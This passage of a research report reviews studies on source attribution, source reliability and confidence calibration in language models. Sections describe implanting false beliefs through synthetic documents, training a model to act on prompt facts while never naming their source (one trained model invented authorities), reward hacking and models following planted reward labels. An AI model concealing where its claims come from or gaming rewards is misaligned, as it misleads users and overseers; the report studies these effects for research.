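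Guan also asked how confidence in a belief changes when a trusted expert calls its explanation "a mystery". People had lost 0.61 points of confidence in their religious beliefs and 1.13 in their scientific ones. The gap was wider when models answered in the role of the same people, with confidence ratings falling by 1.01 to 1.58 points for the scientific beliefs but by almost nothing for the religious ones.

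### A track record of tested forecasts

Guan's last experiment gave the models evidence of reliability that they could check. In a fictional village, two men forecast the state of a river every week. A log showed their forecasts for twenty weeks beside what had happened. One man was right 18 times and the other 10 times, which is no better than tossing a coin. The models then rated claims from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to be true, depending on which man endorsed them. The effect of the record is

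$$D = C_{\text{strong}} - C_{\text{weak}},$$

the difference between the ratings with the better and the worse forecaster.

All six models used the record for new river forecasts, with differences of 15.5 to 41.1 points. Models can therefore discount a weak source when shown evidence of its weakness. Five of the six also applied the record to hidden natural causes, such as whether a fever starts in the goat pens, with differences of 18.2 to 30.3 points. It is less clear that this was justified, because skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever. Llama 3.3 gave the better forecaster only 3.3 extra points on such causes, which may be the more careful response.

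For spiritual causes, such as a fever sent by the spirits of a burial ground, the difference was never more than 5.8 points. The models already gave these claims almost no credence, so the ratings had little room to fall. Guan therefore repeated the test with the models playing villagers who believe in spirits. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still gave the record much more weight for natural causes (25 to 26 points) than for spiritual ones (5 to 9). The gap disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B, so its earlier result was probably due only to the low starting ratings. The repeated test used one response per prompt.

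In some prompts, the better forecaster also said that he made his forecasts by reading a marked post in the water every morning, by relying on an intuitive sense of the river, or by learning from a river spirit. His record of 18 correct forecasts was the same in each case. The table shows how many extra points he got on natural causes because of his record.

| Model | Reads a marked post | Intuition | River spirit |
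|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.0 | 11.4 | 14.1 |

All four models gave the forecaster less weight when he did not measure anything. Mentioning a spirit might make him seem less sensible, which could explain much of the drop in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, but not why Haiku and Qwen marked him down at least as much for intuition. Guan suggests that these two models respond to the lack of a method that anyone could check. The averages cover only eight claims, and the models had only the forecaster's word that he read the post.

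## Training on documents whose source is marked

Models make little use of what they know about a particular news site, which may be partly due to their training. Pretraining mixes documents from every kind of source, usually without labeling where each came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that a model then has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried adding source labels to the training documents.

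Researchers have trained models on source-marked documents so that they can name the document behind a fact, or so that they learn more from reliable documents than from unreliable ones. Success at one aim does not guarantee success at the other. A model could name the source of a rumour and still treat the rumour as true. It could also learn less from an unreliable source but later be unable to name that source.

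### Giving every document an identifier

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to cite the document from which it learned a fact. They wrote 100,000 documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. For example, one document gives Lora Johnston's date of birth and her employer, Microsoft Teams, along with six facts about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown and Kyle Goodwin. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", joins the first three letters of the four last names in random order.

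The researchers started from TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it in stages:

1. They prepared four versions of the documents. One had no identifiers. The others had the identifier before the first word, after the last word, or after every sentence.
2. They continued pretraining on each version. Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, which lets a model draw on one document while it predicts the next. In early experiments this severely hurt citation, because the model linked an identifier to facts from neighbouring documents. The researchers therefore blocked attention between documents.
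3. They fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents. Asked where Lora Johnston works, it learned to write "Microsoft Teams" and then "bro-goo-aus-joh".
4. They tested it on the other half. The model had read these documents and their identifiers in pretraining, but had never practised citing them.

For a question $z$, an answer $r$ and an identifier $c$, the fine-tuning maximised

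$$\log P(r \mid z) + \log P(c \mid z, r).$$

The second term trains the model to find a document for an answer it has already given.

The model cited sources poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model linked the identifier to the whole document, whereas a test question concerns one fact. The model cited sources much better when the identifier followed every sentence. The table gives results for that version on the untouched half of the documents, with two kinds of identifier.

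| Identifier | Correct answers | Correct document, when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of last names | 88.8% | 47.3% |
| Random eight-digit number | 95.9% | 39.8% |

Multiplying the columns shows that the model got both the answer and the document right for about 42% of questions with name-based identifiers and 38% with random numbers. The random numbers serve as a control because a model could guess part of "bro-goo-aus-joh" from the name Johnston in the question but could not guess an arbitrary number.

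Repeating the identifier increased the amount of pretraining text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Khalifa and colleagues also tried placing the identifier only once, at the end of each document. After answering, the model then had to recite the rest of the document before it wrote the identifier. This produced reasonable citations with less damage to the model, but made every answer longer.

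Data augmentation, which here means showing the same facts in several arrangements, was also necessary. The main experiments used three shuffled versions of each document. Citations improved only when the facts changed order and stayed with their own identifier. When the researchers instead copied facts into other, randomly chosen documents, only the model's answers to questions improved. Copying also gives a fact more than one correct source, which makes any particular one harder to name.

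The experiment does not show whether the model would withhold a citation for an answer it had invented. Every training question had a supporting document, and in testing the researchers restricted the model to existing identifiers. It therefore had to cite a real document even when its answer was wrong, and the citation score excluded wrong answers. A model that tracked evidential status would also need to learn when to cite nothing.

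### Citing real documents

In this experiment, a correct citation identified a document that both supported the answer and was where the model had learned it. Lora Johnston's employer, for example, appeared in only one document. On the real web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, so a model may cite a page that supports its claim well without having learned the claim there.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 models on real text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl web pages and scientific papers, along with invented documents that the models could not have seen before. Each document's title served as its identifier. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for the 7-billion-parameter model.

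| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on citations only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title after each passage | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Added questions and answers | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Putting the title after each fact hardly helped, although it had worked on the synthetic biographies. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rigid sentences of the earlier study. In real documents, authors spread information over several paragraphs, and a question may paraphrase it.

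The last row adds two kinds of generated questions and answers. Some questions name a document and ask about its contents, so the model practises going from source to fact. Others need information from several documents and have answers that cite each one, so it also practises the reverse. The additions came to about seven times the original 390 million tokens. Citations on the invented documents were still improving when the researchers increased the additions to 16 times the original text.

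In a further experiment on the invented documents, repetition alone taught the model to recognise documents but not to cite them. After ordinary training with titles, the model could name the title of 27.0% of documents when shown the full text. More passes over the same text raised this to 74.6%, but accuracy in naming the document behind its own answer to a question fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the added questions and answers, the model reached 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

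Guessing a title that resembles its answer helps a model cite the right source, but does not explain most of its correct citations. About 40% of citations were correct even in the groups of questions where many other titles were closer in meaning to the answer than the right one, compared with 55.9% where the right title was easiest to guess.

Huang and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1, tested without further training, never cited the right web page or paper, although it answered questions about the papers very well. The comparison with their own models is less informative because they restricted those models to valid titles but could not restrict GPT-4.1. Some of the web pages also had titles generated by a language model, which GPT-4.1 could not have learned.

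Few other groups have changed training in this way. The 2025 survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* counted 25 studies of attribution from parametric knowledge. Eighteen tested unmodified models, and only three changed a model's architecture or training objective.

### Labels for datasets and websites

A label can also cover a whole dataset. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets a tag and trained each of two 8-billion-parameter models on two versions of every example. One version was the ordinary question and answer, and the other added a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later puts the marker before a question, the model adds a tag to its answer.

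The models named the right dataset for about 96% of test questions, averaged over the five datasets. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters reached 98–99%. Since the test questions were not in the training data, a correct tag shows only which dataset a question and answer resemble. The model may have learned the answer somewhere else. Mo and colleagues argue that their models do more than recognise style, because accuracy stayed high when they rewrote open questions as multiple choice. But the rewritten questions kept their topics, which differ across the five datasets, so the models could still have used topic to identify the dataset.

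Outside tools can also search for the documents behind an answer without asking the model. *DataDignity* (2026) tests such tools on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, mixed with decoys that cover the same topics but lack the crucial facts. The tools rank documents by how well each one supports the answer, so they too can find a document that supports the answer well but that the model never relied on.

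Another approach puts a document's web address at the top. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) does this for the first 90% of pretraining and leaves the addresses out for the rest, so the finished model works without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens did as well on standard tests as one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for topic or educational quality had no noticeable effect on learning speed. This is mildly discouraging for simple labels such as "measured" or "opinion", because a quality score is closer than a web address to a statement of how well a document supports its claims, though learning speed doesn't measure how much a model trusts a document.

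Putting a document's address at the top does not teach a model to cite it, because the model learns to predict the text from the source, and citing requires predicting the source from the text. Such labels can also hurt performance. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden type from a short prompt but better at it from a long one. A one-line question about a melting point is also a short prompt.

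### Learning more from a reliable tag

The second aim is for a model to absorb more from sources that have proved reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that ordinary fine-tuning can produce this behaviour. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and they call it implicit because the training procedure isn't designed to produce it.

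The researchers gave famous people made-up names and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the made-up name and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the definition's source. Each tag was a random six-character string, so it had no meaning before training. The data covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each.

In the first stage, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on definitions and on separate documents containing questions and answers. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed, so abc might be defined as Socrates while the answers about abc did not fit him. In this report's terms, the answers test the definitions, although the model only reads the results.

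In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. The researchers then asked about the new names and scored the answers as if every definition were true. Over 20 runs, each with fresh tags and names, the model answered better about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small for questions like those in training and larger when the researchers asked directly who xyz was. The training loss was almost the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag.

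The effect depended on how well the tag predicted whether a definition agreed with the answers. If a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it. When the tags were 95% predictive, the model relied on them more than on the answers. It absorbed first-stage definitions more when they had the reliable tag but contradicted the answers than when they had the unreliable tag but fitted the answers.

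When the researchers introduced a third tag that the model had never seen, the model answered direct questions about names carrying that tag better than questions about names with the reliable tag. This suggests that the model partly learned to discount the unreliable tag, but it does not explain why a tag with a perfect record did worse than an unknown one. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model learns to rank two familiar sources than that it learns to trust a reliable one.

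The basic effect also appeared in several other language models and in a small image classifier. It first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also depended on word order. For direct questions, it appeared only when the famous name came last in the definition. This fits the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

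### What the tag changes inside the model

One possible mechanism involves gradients, which are the directions in which training would change a model's weights. Let $\nabla D_i$ be the gradient for definition $i$ and $\nabla Q_{ij}$ the gradient for the $j$th question about the same name. The researchers measured

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\left(\nabla D_i, \nabla Q_{ij}\right),$$

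where $n$ is the number of definitions and $k$ the number of questions for each. A high value means that training on a definition also pushes the model towards the matching answers. After the first stage, the value was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, even though the model had not yet trained on them. This fits the results, but does not explain why the gradients came to align.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used a linear probe to try to identify which tag had come with a made-up name's definition, based on the model's activations while it processed a question about that name. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance, but it succeeded when the made-up name came before the tag. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn more from one source than another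 without keeping an accessible record of which source it learned from. If so, training a model to weigh sources would not enable it to report them.

### How deeply a model believes what it has read

Random tags are far simpler than the signs of credibility in real documents, such as the name of a university or a laboratory. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such signs while studying how to implant false beliefs.

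The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning on 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible recent events to obvious errors such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

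They measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge, in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related tasks? It might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does it keep the claim under pressure? The researchers told it that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it.
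- **Internal representation.** Do its activations resemble those for true statements?

Fine-tuned models mostly passed the first two tests, except on the most implausible claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Longer reasoning did not help much, and Qwen3 32B rarely abandoned an implanted belief while reasoning. Models that received the claim only in a prompt also used it in related tasks, but often gave it up when challenged.

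On the third test, a standard truth probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, whose beliefs collapsed under pressure, so the standard probe alone is a poor measure of how deeply a model holds a belief. The researchers then built a stricter probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims, added 20 subjects they had not altered, and trained the probe to separate true from false on all but one subject at a time. It identified most implanted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training and three of the five about earlier events. The probe may have detected an oddity of style rather than disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

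Even a belief that passes these tests may not influence behaviour as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to reward hack.

Belief depth is also separate from evidential status. All 40,000 documents about a claim come from one invented description, so they count as at most one source by He and Yu's definition. The model still ends up with a robust belief in the claim, without any evidence for it.

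### Changing who makes the claim

To test the effect of credibility, Slocum and colleagues rewrote finished sets of documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. The three versions implanted the claims about equally well. A fourth version replaced technical terms with everyday language and did somewhat worse on some tests. The drop is hard to interpret because the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and the most affected test used highly technical descriptions.

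Other changes mattered more. Starting from a set of poor documents, the researchers found large gains from removing contradictions and from stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

The researchers put a warning at the top of each document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the model classified the documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted all but the most implausible claims about as well as it did without the warning. Similarly, models could rate news sites as sources but did not use the ratings.

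The researchers prevented the belief by training the model on conversations in which an instruction described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it states in its normal character. If that is right, preventing the belief depends on whether the model has a separate role to which it can attach the false claim.

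### Why a random tag mattered more than a famous name

The two studies seem to disagree, but they tested different things.

| | Random tags | Names of people and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data show that the marker predicts truth? | Yes, through questions and answers | No |
| Support for each claim | One short definition | About 40,000 documents |
| Comparison | Two sources in one model | Separate versions of the documents |

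The random tag affected what the model learned because it had predicted which definitions agreed with other documents. The names in the synthetic documents did not predict such agreement in the fine-tuning data, so they could help only if pretraining had already taught the model to learn more from reputable sources. The results suggest that it had not, or that the effect was weak.

Repetition may also have hidden an effect of the source. A document from a famous university might teach a model more than an anonymous one if each made the claim once, but after 40,000 documents that all agree, a better source may add little. Repetition can also outweigh credibility in prompts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, 13 open models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed the preference.

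Both training studies also found that consistency between documents matters. The reliable tag was reliable only in that its definitions agreed with other documents, and Slocum and colleagues found that such agreement strengthens belief. As with copied reports, this agreement isn't necessarily evidence that the documents are true.

Researchers could make a direct comparison by giving real institutions a track record during training. Of two groups of institutions, only one group's documents would agree with later questions and answers. The two groups would then make new, conflicting claims, repeated equally often. If the model still learned both sets of claims equally well, the effect of random tags would probably not extend to ordinary signs of credibility.

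### When the label replaces the evidence

A model that learns to rely on a label may follow it even when the label is wrong. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the label to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without labels.

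The nonsense word "Florp" worked just as well in training as the word "reward". Without any labels, the models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. Telling Qwen and Gemma to ignore the label made almost no difference.

As with the random tags, a label's effect depended on how reliable it had been in training. On a set of science questions, a Qwen model followed a misleading label 94.6% of the time if the label had always been right in training, but 5.3% of the time if it had been right half the time.

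If developers mark measured claims in the training data with the word "tested", and the mark is always correct, the model could learn to accept any claim with that mark, even if a user typed the mark. Adding examples with false marks would weaken this habit but also make the mark less informative. A safer design would let only trusted software write the mark, in a part of the input that users and retrieved documents cannot imitate.

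### Believing the prompt without citing it

Training can also stop a model from reporting where a claim came from when it otherwise would. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a "facts" tag in its instructions. Safety researchers could then study how a model behaves when it believes something false, without fine-tuning it again for each claim.

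Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, placing a tag that stated the claim before each document. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to continue from the tag as if the claim were true. They also included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that a claim is false.

The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the claim and never mention the tag or the instructions, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On two public datasets, the trend was similar but the rates were lower.

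A smaller experiment with 40 training claims shows how much of the change concerns citation:

| | Acts on the claim | Acts on it without citing the prompt | Acts on it and cites the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 8% | 22% |
| After training on 500 documents per claim | 57% | 32% | 25% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. The share of answers that accepted the claim and named its source hardly changed, so nearly all the additional acceptance came from answers that didn't name the source. In one example from the main experiment, a trained model presented the claim as established knowledge, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the truth as outdated.

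Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They rewarded a response only if the model acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source. The model then cited the prompt even less often. They acknowledge that this training may have taught the model to hide the source without deepening its belief, because the reward was almost the same as their main measure.

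In other tests, the trained models came close to models fine-tuned on a single claim when answering questions about consequences and estimates, but they gave in more often when a user objected. They also still cited the prompt more often for events after their training, about which they had no knowledge of their own.

To look beyond the models' wording, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they point towards. When the original model processed a false claim from the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared strongly. In the trained models, they appeared no more than they did for true facts. This suggests that the trained models did not internally mark the claim as false. But the researchers checked for signs of falsehood, not for signs of where the claim came from. Afendulev and colleagues found that models use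 a trace in the cache to report whether an answer came from a document, and such a trace could survive in a model that no longer mentions its source.

Developers could reverse the reward scheme and reward the model for naming the prompt whenever it relied on a claim found only there. If the claim were invented, as in the false document about Tokyo, developers could easily tell which source the model should name.

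## Training confidence to match outcomes

A developer has to know the source of a model's belief to reward the model for naming it, but needs only the correct answer to reward the model for stating the right degree of confidence. Correct answers are available for quiz questions and mathematics problems, and for forecasts once the outcome is known.

Of the claims to which a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.9, 90% turn out to be true. The Brier score measures the error of a single stated probability $q$ as

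$$(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 on a true claim and 0.81 on a false one. If the claim has a probability $p$ of being true, the expected cost is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the average penalty is lowest when $q = p$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The absolute difference between $q$ and $a$ is not a proper score because it can reward exaggeration. If $p$ is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same two statements give average penalties of 0.21 and 0.30.

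A model that gets 29% of questions right and states 29% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the correct answers. Moon (2026) nearly produced such a model by accident in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to state better confidence, but in two of three training runs the model ended up stating 29% for about 99% of its answers. Its Brier score still improved. Studies therefore usually report both calibration error and AUC. Calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, while AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

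### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. For pretrained models this works well on multiple-choice questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Moon found a similar change in four families of open models. Between two stages of fine-tuning, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities removed nearly all of the difference, so the training had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information it held about which answers were likely to be right.

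Token probabilities measure confidence less well when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are probable whether or not the reasoning was sound. One remedy is to show the model its answer in a new conversation, ask whether the answer is correct, and measure the probability of "yes".

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works on closed models too. Or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This takes more compute, and a mistake that the model makes every time gets full confidence.

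### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

A correct answer at 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.01 at 0.1.

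The first term is necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer that it knows is wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. With both terms, a model that states its true probability $p$ expects

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper score can take the Brier score's place. The logarithmic score charges $-\ln q$ for a true claim and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a false one. With that score, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0.

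Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model and with a model trained on correctness alone, whose confidence they measured in three ways.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Calibration error on six other datasets |
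|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated number | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated number | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score, stated number | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. However, token probabilities ranked the answers slightly better than the trained confidence did, so on this dataset the training mostly taught the model to state numbers on the right scale. (The small models that Mason and Anand tested had a worse version of this scale problem, since their stated confidence was informative but inverted.) On the six other datasets, the trained confidence also ranked answers better than token probabilities did, with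 an AUC of 0.68 against 0.60, but its calibration error was still large at 0.21.

In mathematics, the reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier did equally well and ranked the answers better. Damani and colleagues also checked whether a prompt could replace the training. When they told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

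The missing paragraphs make this experiment more relevant to evidential status than most calibration work. A model can reduce its penalty by detecting that the evidence for its answer is absent. The overall scores do not show how much of the improvement came from this and how much from identifying hard questions.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained with such rewards learns only from confidence values it already produces. If it nearly always writes 95%, there are few other values to reinforce. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions under which a model cannot increase its reward by answering wrongly on purpose. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well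 as in its answer.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and both errors and "I don't know" score 0, abstaining never scores better than guessing. Even a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 on average by guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose models, data and training methods, so adding a separate test for invented answers doesn't remove the pressure to guess.

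They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. For a confidence threshold $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering then pays if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points, and 0.9 means 9.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy under ordinary grading from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 under grading with a stated penalty of 1 point. The other three models showed the same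 reversal.

This is good evidence that the grading rule determines whether a safeguard looks worth adopting. It does not show that new leaderboards would lead developers to build models that guess less. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A model can therefore abstain often because of the wording, without weighing risk. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct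 and asked whether to give it, the models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Training on thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to decide when to answer at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but at least 93% when Moon also asked it to keep replies short. A Qwen model trained the same way did better. At a threshold not used in training, it scored higher than it would have by never answering.

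Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon converted the model's probability of "yes, this is correct" into a calibrated one and let the program answer only when the calibrated probability was above the threshold. The program answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9. The conversion requires questions with known answers, and it did not always transfer to other datasets. When Moon calibrated it on trivia and applied it to a second dataset at a threshold of 0.75, the system did worse than one that never answers.

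*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries a different way to train the threshold into the model. It notes that an ordinary fixed penalty teaches the model one fixed threshold, and reports that its method lets users set the confidence target without an external program.

### Two claims at 0.9

Even if a model's 0.9 always meant 90%, its confidence would not show what a claim rests on, but a scoring rule can still reward the model for keeping track. Take a system that measured one alloy's melting point with a sensor and calculated another's from a table of constants. In each case there is an 80% chance that the basis is sound. If it is, the claim is true, and if it isn't, the claim has an even chance of being true. Both claims then deserve

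$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

Now the system learns that the sensor was broken. Its confidence in the measured claim should fall to 0.5, while its confidence in the calculated one should stay at 0.9. If it learned instead that the table had an error, only its confidence in the calculated claim should fall.

Before the news, the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 per claim, whether or not a model tracks what each claim rests on. After the news, leaving confidence in the measured claim at 0.9 gives an expected penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for lowering it to 0.5. Lowering confidence in both claims to 0.5 raises the expected penalty on the calculated one from 0.09 to 0.25. Developers could therefore use an ordinary scoring rule to train some sensitivity to evidential status, by asking for confidence again after news that undermines the basis of one claim but not the other. Damani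 and colleagues scored each answer only once, so their training could not have rewarded this sensitivity.

A model reporting someone else's claim must also keep the speaker's confidence separate from its own. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and ten models sentences in which someone believes that a statement is, say, "likely" or "doubtful", and asked how probable the speaker thinks it is. Seven models gave numbers much like people's, but the models' numbers depended far more than people's did on whether the statement was true. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two studies whose scientists called their findings "probable". The headline on climate change used "conclude", and the one linking vaccines to autism used "suggests". The scepticism was justified, but a reader could not tell from the headlines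 that both teams had expressed the same confidence. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at separating a speaker's confidence from their own.

### Consistent answers that give way

A model may not hold a belief firmly even if it gives the same answer in every sample. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

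That figure comes from a pilot with one model, and the drops in the main tests were mostly smaller. Those tests covered four models and two kinds of pressure. In one, other agents discussed the question before the model answered. In the other, the model read a passage attributed to a source such as a friend, a blog or an academic paper. Some contexts asserted a wrong answer, while others contained only true facts about one, such as facts about Leibniz before a question about Newton.

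Xu and colleagues suspected that isolated facts give way most easily. They therefore asked about related facts as well and calculated

$$S = \hat{p}\,\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i^{\,1/m},$$

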